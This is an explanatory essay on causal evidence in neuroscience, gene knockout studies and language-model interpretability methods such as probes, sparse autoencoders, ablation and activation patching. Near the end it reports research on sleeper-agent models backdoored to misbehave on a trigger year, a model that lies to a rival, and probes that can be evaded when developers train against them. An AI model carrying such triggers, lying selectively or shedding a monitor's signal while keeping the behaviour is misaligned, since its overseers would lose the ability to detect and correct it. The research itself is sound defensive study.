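Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found, in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, that briefly silencing a brain region can make its normal role seem larger than it is. Many neuroscientists prefer temporary silencing to destroying a region because it gives the brain no time to compensate for the loss, which could make the region's role seem smaller than it is.

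Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes experiments on rats trained to press a lever twice, about 0.7 seconds apart. Temporarily silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug disrupted the skill in all five rats that received it, and stimulating the motor cortex with light disrupted it in five others. When an injection accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex, the researchers destroyed the region permanently. Ten days later, the rat could still press the lever correctly without having practised. An earlier study by the same laboratory had also found that rats with permanent lesions kept the skill.

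Otchy and colleagues looked for the reason in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. A region called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. In five other birds, a drug that silenced Nif turned the song into something like the babbling of a young bird within about 20 minutes. This was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC, because injecting it just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect.

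The team then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, HVC's background activity collapsed and then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds sang as before. In a simulation, HVC was a chain of neuron groups, each triggering the next. Without input from Nif, the activity slowed and often died out before the end, and it recovered once the simulated neurons adjusted their sensitivity to restore their usual activity. The real songs also slowed and broke off early before recovering. Otchy and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

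Otchy and colleagues call Nif's role in adult song permissive, because HVC needs input from Nif to keep working but that input doesn't carry the song. An instructive region would supply information that the behaviour depends on. Anderson and Sternberg explain the difference with a car, which won't run without petrol but goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either the petrol or the accelerator stops the car, so a removal experiment can't distinguish a permissive role from an instructive one.

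Silencing Nif caused the bad singing, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Nif stores the song. Anderson and Sternberg draw a different lesson from the same study, arguing that a harmless lesion shows only that a region isn't essential, since other regions may have taken over. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* likewise treats recovery after a lesion as ambiguous. In the finches, other regions are unlikely to have relearned the song, because each bird recovered its own distinctive song without practice. But a test after recovery measures a brain that has already adjusted, so it can't show how much Nif contributed before the lesion.

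Stimulation can also put the brain into states that never occur naturally. If two groups of neurons normally take turns, like the muscles that bend and straighten a leg, a flash of light that activates both at once shows how the circuit responds to such a state. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes efforts to stimulate neurons only in patterns that the circuit itself produces. This makes the results easier to apply to normal behaviour, but researchers first need good recordings to know which patterns are natural. Using natural patterns also doesn't prevent the brain from adjusting. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* warns that any manipulation moves the brain into a new state, perhaps with different attention, which may itself change the behaviour.

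### Several ways to remove one gene

Gene experiments can give similarly conflicting results depending on the method. In zebrafish, knocking down the gene *egfl7* causes severe defects in the blood vessels, but most fish with a mutation that disables the gene look normal. Either the knockdown chemical does damage of its own, or the mutants compensate. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe a test in which researchers gave the mutants the chemical. These fish have no working gene to knock down, so any severe defects would have to come from the chemical's side effects, but few or none appeared. The mutants also made more of certain related proteins, while the knockdown fish did not.

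This answer doesn't hold for every gene. Zebrafish with a disabled *klf2a* gene also lack the defects that earlier knockdown studies reported. *klf2a sh317 Mutant Zebrafish Do Not Recapitulate Morpholino-Induced Vascular and Haematopoietic Phenotypes* considers side effects of the morpholinos used in those studies a possible explanation.

Part of the compensation comes from the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues, 2026) explains that many mutations produce a faulty RNA, which the cell breaks down, and that the breakdown increases the activity of genes with similar sequences, some of which can do the mutated gene's job. In mouse cells with a faulty version of the gene *Actg1*, the related gene *Actg2* stayed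 more active even after the researchers added a working copy of *Actg1*, so the trigger was not the loss of the protein. Deleting the whole gene leaves no RNA to break down, so it triggers little or no compensation of this kind and often does more harm than a small mutation.

A knockdown can trigger compensation too. *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* reports that cutting the RNA of *Actg1*, without altering the gene, increased the activity of *Actg2*. Compensation may not be common in all organisms, since *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* found no sign that it was widespread in wild yeast.

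The expression P(y | do(x)) assumes that it doesn't matter how someone sets x. *Claim causality with clarity* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2023) lists this among the basic assumptions of causal inference, which require that a treatment not come in different versions with different effects. Mutation, deletion and knockdown break this assumption because they are different ways of removing a protein and can have different effects. Researchers who make a claim about what a gene does therefore have to report how they removed the protein and how long the organism had to adjust.

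### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

*"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary* (Yoshihara and Yoshihara, 2018) argues that biologists misuse the phrase "necessary and sufficient" and draw wrong conclusions as a result. A Nature editorial (2018) on the paper estimated that 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience use the phrase. In logic, it means "if and only if". For example, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for being a square, because every square has these properties and everything with these properties is a square. No experiment on a gene shows this kind of relationship, since other genes might also trigger the process, and the gene might fail to trigger it in other conditions.

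Anderson and Sternberg reply that biologists use the phrase as shorthand for two experimental results and that other biologists understand it. They accept that it is more ambiguous in neuroscience, where researchers usually manipulate whole populations of cells. For example, if activating 100 neurons makes a mouse attack and silencing the same 100 stops it, ten of the neurons might trigger attacks while a different ten keep the mouse alert enough to fight. The population would then be both necessary and sufficient, though no single neuron was either. Anderson and Sternberg suggest adding "as a population" to the phrase.

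Yoshihara and Yoshihara would replace "necessary" with "indispensable" and "sufficient" with "inducing". "Inducing" is an improvement, because it doesn't suggest that nothing else is needed. "Indispensable" has the same problem as "necessary", since Nif is indispensable for singing when it is first lost but not two days later. In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, an essay in The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay argues that sufficiency always depends on conditions. A region that triggers a behaviour in one experiment may not do so when the circuits between it and the muscles are in a different chemical state. She would rather researchers put perturbation results into models of how the system changes over time. That would be more useful than a change of wording, though it is much harder.

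### A neuron's role as a question about mediation

Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that most neuroscientists really want to know whether a neuron passes on the influence of a stimulus to behaviour. If the neuron is the only route, the calculation is simple. With s for the stimulus, r for the neuron's activity and b for the behaviour, the effect of the neuron on behaviour is:

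effect of r on b = Cov(s, b) / Cov(s, r)

Here Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. Suppose a light raises a neuron's firing by 10 spikes a second and makes a mouse 20 percentage points more likely to press a lever. The formula then gives an effect of 2 points for each extra spike a second. But if the light also affects the lever-pressing circuits through an unrecorded neuron, the recorded neuron's true effect could be zero, and the formula would still give 2 points. Since researchers typically record a tiny fraction of the brain, Jones and Kording conclude that this analysis is usually impossible.

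They would ask for four kinds of evidence together. The neuron's activity should correlate with the stimulus and the behaviour, silencing it should abolish the behaviour, activating it should produce the behaviour, and no parallel pathway should carry the same activity. Experiments that provide all four are rare, and Jones and Kording think they are generally not feasible in mammals. The standard is also strict, because in a redundant system like the "either A or B" example, A fails the silencing and parallel-pathway tests even though it transmits the signal.

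### Stimulation as an instrumental variable

A less ambitious aim is to measure the effect of one neuron on another despite hidden inputs. An instrumental variable, like the lottery for training places, changes the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a randomly flickering laser as the instrument. The laser activates neuron X, and researchers measure whether neuron Y's activity varies with the flicker. Hidden inputs may drive both neurons, but they are unrelated to the flicker, so their influence cancels out on average. In a simulation of two unconnected neurons that share a hidden input, the instrumental estimate converged to zero as the amount of data grew, while ordinary regression converged to a positive effect.

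Pospisil and colleagues call the full set of causal effects between neurons in a brain the effectome. A fly's brain has more than 100,000 neurons, and so about 10 billion possible effects, far too many to estimate one by one. Only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so they start by assuming that the other effects are probably near zero, then revise that assumption to fit the data. In simulations, this reduced the error at least tenfold. But they based the simulated brain on the same wiring diagram, with some errors added, so the starting assumption was bound to be roughly right. It may be less accurate in a real brain, since the wiring diagram predicted the measured responses poorly in the worm atlas. Enough data would eventually correct a bad starting assumption, but the method's advantage would shrink.

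The laser is a valid instrument for estimating X's effect on Y only if it affects Y through X alone. The most common kind of optogenetics illuminates a whole patch of tissue. In *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) consider a flash that activates neurons A and B, of which only B drives C. Because A and B fire together, A also appears to drive C.

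Their solution uses the refractory period, a few milliseconds after a neuron fires when it can't fire again. Whether a neuron happens to be refractory when the flash arrives is close to random. In an invented example, the flash makes B fire in 60% of trials if B is ready and never if it is refractory. C then fires in 30% of the first group of trials and 12% of the second. The effect of B on C is the difference in C's firing divided by the difference in B's:

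(0.30 − 0.12) / (0.60 − 0) = 0.30

A spike from B therefore makes C 30 percentage points more likely to fire. C fires at the same rate whether or not A is refractory, so A's effect on C is zero.

In practice, a neuron is more likely to be refractory when the whole network is busy, and that network activity also affects C. Lepperød and colleagues therefore subtract C's activity just before the flash, as in difference-in-differences. In simulated networks, the combined method separated real connections from false ones better than the usual correlations did. It still relies on strong assumptions, which fail if, for example, the spike that made B refractory is still affecting C when the flash arrives.

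## What recorded activations show about a neural network

A researcher can record every activation in a neural network, so the unrecorded neurons that mislead neuroscientists need not be a problem. Confounding remains a problem because the prompt influences both every activation and the output. Adjusting for the prompt can't fully remove this confounding, because with fixed weights the same prompt always produces the same activations, and a researcher who only observes never sees a component take two different values on the same prompt. Methods that only read activations therefore give evidence of association, the lowest level of the causal ladder.

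### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. Suppose the property is whether a prompt is harmful. The researcher labels a set of prompts, runs them through the network and records one layer's activations for each, a list of numbers h. A linear probe then computes:

ŷ = g(W h + b)

Here W holds a weight for each activation, b is a constant, and g turns the result into a probability that the prompt is harmful. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the probe's errors on the labelled prompts, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new prompts.

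A probe is a model trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that high accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from that layer, but not that later layers use it. Low accuracy doesn't prove the property is absent, because a more complex probe might find it. But a complex probe may also compute the property from other information.

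John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training a probe on random labels as well as the real ones, to check how much of its accuracy comes from the probe itself. If it scored 95% on the real labels and 93% on the random ones, most of its accuracy would come from its capacity to memorise.

### Decodable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still distinguish past from present in new sentences with up to about 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In one design, accuracy was 82.8% for the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% for one trained on mixed tenses.

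Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started one type of network with random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 84% to 60%.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, an early language model, used the information that probes could find in its last layer. They trained a probe for a property, deleted the direction in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, compared with its accuracy of about 94% before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

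| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but deleting that information did not harm the model's predictions. The result for parts of speech is good evidence that the model uses them, because deleting random directions did much less damage. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because the procedure deleted 738 directions and deleting any 738 would have ruined the predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, but six is too few to measure a correlation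 well.

In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance can't prove that a network doesn't use a property, because another pathway may carry the same information.

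Single units can mislead in a similar way. Researchers have long described units in image-recognition networks by the kind of image that excites them most, much as neuroscientists use tuning curves. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this with an index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class of image and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that penalised selective units. In one network, this cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2 percentage points. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity instead lowered accuracy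 in every network.

These experiments show that networks don't need selective units to classify images, but not whether an ordinary network uses the selective units it has. On that question, Leavitt and Morcos cite an earlier study in which removing a selective unit impaired recognition of particular classes, but not always the unit's preferred class.

### Breaking activations into features

A probe can find only properties that the researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network used to find properties without labels. Researchers developed SAEs because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own pattern across many neurons, called a direction, and only a few concepts are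 active at once.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual design. The SAE rebuilds a layer's activations, x, as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

One part of the SAE, the encoder, calculates the amounts z from x. The decoder multiplies each amount by its direction d and adds up the results. Each pair of an amount and a direction is called a feature, and a feature fires when its amount is above zero. In its basic form, training minimises:

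‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The squared difference penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the sum multiplied by λ penalises heavy use of features, which keeps most of them at zero. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues turned 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time, depending on the setting.

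The penalty strongly influences which features an SAE uses to describe activations. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations 3 and 4. An SAE could describe these activations as 3 units of a feature along the first neuron plus 4 units of a feature along the second. It could also describe them as 5 units of a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty favours the single feature because 5 is less than 3 + 4. This choice does not depend on what the network's later layers do with the activations.

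Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the right features, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three designs found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the best design found 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found a network's real features, if the network has any.

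### Describing features automatically

Labeling 73,728 features by hand is impractical, so researchers use a language model. In Korznikov and colleagues' method, the model reads up to 15 of the passages that make a feature fire most strongly and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A separate copy of the model is then given the description and 100 other passages, half of which make the feature fire, and predicts which ones do. The description's score is the share of correct predictions.

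A high score means the description predicts when the feature fires. Joshi and colleagues compare such evidence with the claims researchers usually want to make. The rows on SAEs and descriptions come from their table of methods, and the row on probes comes from their refusal example.

| Method | Claim researchers want to make | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The layer represents or computes refusal | Refusal is decodable from the layer |
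| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the network's own unique set of concepts | The features rebuild the activations accurately while few are active |
| Automatic description | The feature stands for the concept in the description | The description predicts when the feature fires on new text |

Joshi and colleagues place the evidence in all three rows at the level of association, and the claims about SAEs and descriptions two levels higher, at the counterfactual level.

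Some newer methods train a language model to answer questions about activations. Barez and colleagues warn that such a model may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and guess the answer from that. For example, if asked whether a chatbot was about to refuse, it might answer yes because the prompt was a harmful request, without detecting any sign of refusal in the activations.

### Random networks and a dead salmon

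Brain imaging had a similar problem earlier. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in 8,064 small volumes of the scan. Sixteen volumes passed a common significance threshold of one in a thousand, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. With that many comparisons, we would expect about eight to pass by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, none passed, even at a much looser threshold.

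Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT. They replaced all its weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

Unlike the salmon's brain, which had no information about the photographs, a random network has information about its input. It gives each word an arbitrary but consistent code, so a probe can learn from the labels that the code for "dreadful" usually means a bad review. The probe's accuracy is real and would remain after correcting for multiple comparisons, but it doesn't come from anything the network has learned.

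Méloux and colleagues therefore propose testing each finding against random networks. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then calculates:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a finding is significant at the usual 5% level only if the trained network beats all 20.

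For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer passed the new test, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In a third experiment, probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, which already contained some geographical information, but the final layers of the trained model still did clearly better. Méloux and colleagues call the test a very low bar. Passing it shows that training made a property easier to decode, but not that the network uses it.

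Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can produce features that score well on automated interpretability tests even when the network's weights are random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, which suggests that consistent word codes are enough for a good score.

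However, the features in random networks tended to fire on one word or a few, whereas those in the later layers of trained networks fired on a wider range. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can't show that SAEs learn anything from trained networks. They don't rule out that SAEs do.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. When they allowed the feature directions to move only a limited distance from random starting points, descriptions of the features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. But each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning. SAEs with fixed random directions were clearly worse than normal SAEs at reconstructing the activations, accounting for 58% of the variation compared with 85%.

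Interventions might separate real features from random ones better than recorded activations do. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that random features had no interpretable effect on a model's output, even in late layers. But when Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on editing facts, those with partly random directions did as well as normal ones.

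### Larger models

The networks in the 2020 studies were tiny by current standards, but in larger models, too, a probe can decode information that the model does not use. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested models with pairs of questions, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A. A probe could read the correct direction from the activations even though the models' yes-or-no answers did not express it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's activations as it read one of several sentences, then asked it which sentence was affected. A probe could locate the disturbance even when the model's answer was wrong.

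A probe can also succeed at layers where changing the activations has comparatively little effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text. A probe that used all the activations could distinguish two tasks perfectly at every layer because the tasks used different words. A probe restricted to a single direction worked from the first layer to layer 15, but changing the activations had by far its largest effect at layer 5.

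*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) helps to explain these gaps. It used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into features, then ranked them separately by their importance to a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the output much more often than removing the same number of random features or features that mattered only to the probe. Probes therefore seem to pick up both signals that the model uses and by-products that it doesn't.

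*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that restricting probes to directions with a large influence on later layers made them much better for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change behaviour. The median improvement ranged from 17% for Llama models to 118% for Gemma models. The restricted probes detected concepts nearly as well as before, so detection had depended little on the directions that were excluded.

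### When a correlation is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe detects. A probe that reliably predicts dangerous behaviour would be useful even if it detected only a by-product of the behaviour's cause, just as haemoglobin A1c is useful for predicting diabetes.

Barez and colleagues cite a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) of "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers recorded a model's activations on questions about whether it was doing something dangerous, each paired with the answer "yes" or "no". They subtracted the average activations for "no" from those for "yes", and scored new prompts by how far their activations lay in the resulting direction. A randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher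 than a randomly chosen prompt without it more than 99% of the time, although the question-and-answer examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

This result is impressive, but the planted behaviour had an unusually large effect on the activations, and MacDiarmid and colleagues thought many other directions would have worked too. A dangerous tendency that arose by accident might affect the activations much less.

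*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a probe could decode a model's errors on medical questions from its activations, but adding a fixed direction to those activations did not correct the errors. The correlation between the probe's confidence about a question and the effect of steering on that question was −0.002. The probe could still help decide when the model should decline to answer.

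Such uses require the correlation to hold wherever people rely on the probe, and small changes can weaken it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* reports that probes became less accurate when researchers reworded or renumbered the sentences without retraining the probes.

A probe can fail more severely when two things that always occurred together in its training examples no longer do. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that never answered truthfully when it was talking to a rival. A truth probe fitted on conversations with an ally broke down in conversations with the rival. If a model always tells an ally the truth, "this is true" and "this is what I will say" coincide in every training example, and the probe may learn either. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the truth perfectly, but fitting it required knowing which kinds of conversation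 to include and what the true answers were.

Acting on the probe's output may also break its correlation with the behaviour, as in the Lucas critique. If developers train a model until the probe stops raising alarms, the model may lose the pattern that the probe detects but keep the behaviour. The risk is greater when the pattern is only a by-product, because the model can lose it without changing what it does.

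## Intervening inside a neural network

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information in its activations, which reading them can't show, by overwriting some of them while the network runs and seeing how the output changes. The weights stay the same, and every later layer computes as usual from the altered values.

Most of these experiments use transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. At the end, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A token whose logit is 3 higher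 than another's is about 20 times as probable.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Suppose a head's output is 11 when a prompt names a woman and 9 when it names a man. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, mean ablation sets it to the average, 10, and resample ablation uses the head's output on some other prompt, which could be 9 or 11. Only the difference between 9 and 11 carries information about the prompt, but zero ablation also removes the constant 10, which later layers may need. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used averages instead. Resample ablation is also noisy because the result depends on which other prompt supplies the value. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore used 15 other prompts for each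 test.

Activation patching is the same operation as resample ablation, except that the two prompts differ in one chosen respect. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and saves one component's activation. She then runs "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

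Barez and colleagues give a common way to score such a patch:

recovery = (M_patched − M_Colosseum) / (M_Eiffel − M_Colosseum)

Here M could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If M is 6 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 1 after the patch, patching the component recovers half the difference, a score of 0.5. The score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so it is awkward to interpret as a share.

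Steering changes the activations h to h + αv, where v is a direction and α is a strength that the researcher chooses. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations on two groups of prompts, such as requests the model refuses and requests it answers. Unlike a patch, which uses a value that the component took on some prompt, steering can push activations to any value. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied a feature by up to 15.

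### A circuit in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference over all the sentences was 3.56.

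They began by looking for the attention heads that affect the answer directly:

1. They ran the model on a sentence and recorded its activations and the gap between the two names' logits.
2. They ran it on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name appears twice.
3. They ran the first sentence again with one head's output taken from the second run. They changed this output only along routes to the final scores that pass through no other head.
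4. They averaged the change in the gap over many sentences, then repeated the procedure for each of the model's 144 heads.

Patching three heads in late layers greatly reduced the gap. Patching two others increased it, so those two normally lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues guess that these two heads stop the model from being too confident, but didn't test this.

On average, the three helpful heads gave 59% of their attention to "Mary". In a separate test, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it read only from a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers because the heads copy the name they read.

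Wang and colleagues then investigated why the name movers read from "Mary" and not "John". They repeated the patching, changing only what reaches the name movers, and found four earlier heads that steer them away from "John". Those four rely in turn on heads that detect a repeated name. The signal is mainly about position. Patching the four heads reduced the gap, and changing the recorded position of the first "John" produced at least 88% of that reduction, while changing the names and keeping the positions produced less than 8%.

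The resulting circuit has 26 heads and carries out a simple procedure: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that some name appears twice. The circuit alone kept 87% of the original gap.

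In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should get worse together if the circuit is complete. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or one whole group at a time. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, a difference almost as large as the original gap, so the circuit is incomplete.

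The circuit still led to a successful prediction. If the model depends on detecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

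### Networks and brains as objects of experiment

McGrath and colleagues point out that causal analysis in neural networks has almost the opposite difficulties from the usual ones. The researcher knows every connection and its strength, can read every variable at once, and can set any of them precisely. Unlike a flash of light in brain tissue, an intervention on one unit doesn't also activate its neighbours. Runs repeat exactly, so the researcher can compare two that differ only in the intervention. The intervention leaves no lasting trace, whereas an animal's brain may change for days after a lesion.

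Researchers can change one unit while holding the rest of the network fixed. The total effect of changing a unit includes the responses of later layers, while the direct effect is what remains when every other unit keeps its original value. Wang and colleagues could measure the influence along a single path through the network. Jones and Kording thought that experiments generally couldn't settle this kind of question in mammals.

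Some problems carry over from neuroscience. Zero ablation can mislead researchers in the same way as silencing Nif in zebra finches, because it removes a component's constant output along with the information it carries. Mean ablation keeps the constant output, so it partly solves the problem, and biologists rarely have an equivalent.

The largest new problem is that nobody knows in advance which variables matter. Biologists can start from cells, genes and proteins, although they may group them wrongly. A network's designers define its neurons and weights, but these often don't match the concepts the network uses. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares the task with studying the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small variables interact and the useful description is at a higher level. Researchers can set every number in a network exactly, but this is of limited help if they don't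 know which combination of numbers represents a concept such as "the name that appeared twice".

### Compensation within a single run

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all the name movers at once. The gap between its scores for the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little to move the correct name to the output took over. Four of the eight main replacements had already behaved much like name movers, while the others had read and copied somewhat differently.

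Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them. McGrath and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights, trained without dropout, and found compensation there too. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Ablating a layer removes its direct effect and may also disrupt later layers, so it should do at least as much damage as losing the direct effect alone. On most prompts and in most layers, it did less damage than that.

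Two changes in later layers explained this. When one attention layer was ablated, a later one contributed more to the right answer, which McGrath and colleagues call the hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

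Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads while models processed ordinary text. They measured compensation as the difference between the change in the right token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. They found compensation across several model families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head raised the right token's logit.

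Perhaps 30% of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from other components taking over. Before producing its final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where the head mattered most, this happened 100% of the time with zero ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with resample ablation. The way a researcher removes a component therefore affects how important it seems, as it does with genes.

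Some apparent compensation may also be ordinary behaviour. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output, even without intervention. The amount cancelled rises and falls with that output. If a layer adds 10 and the next subtracts 2 in response, removing the first layer also removes the subtraction. The net loss is then 8 rather than 10, even though no backup has switched on.

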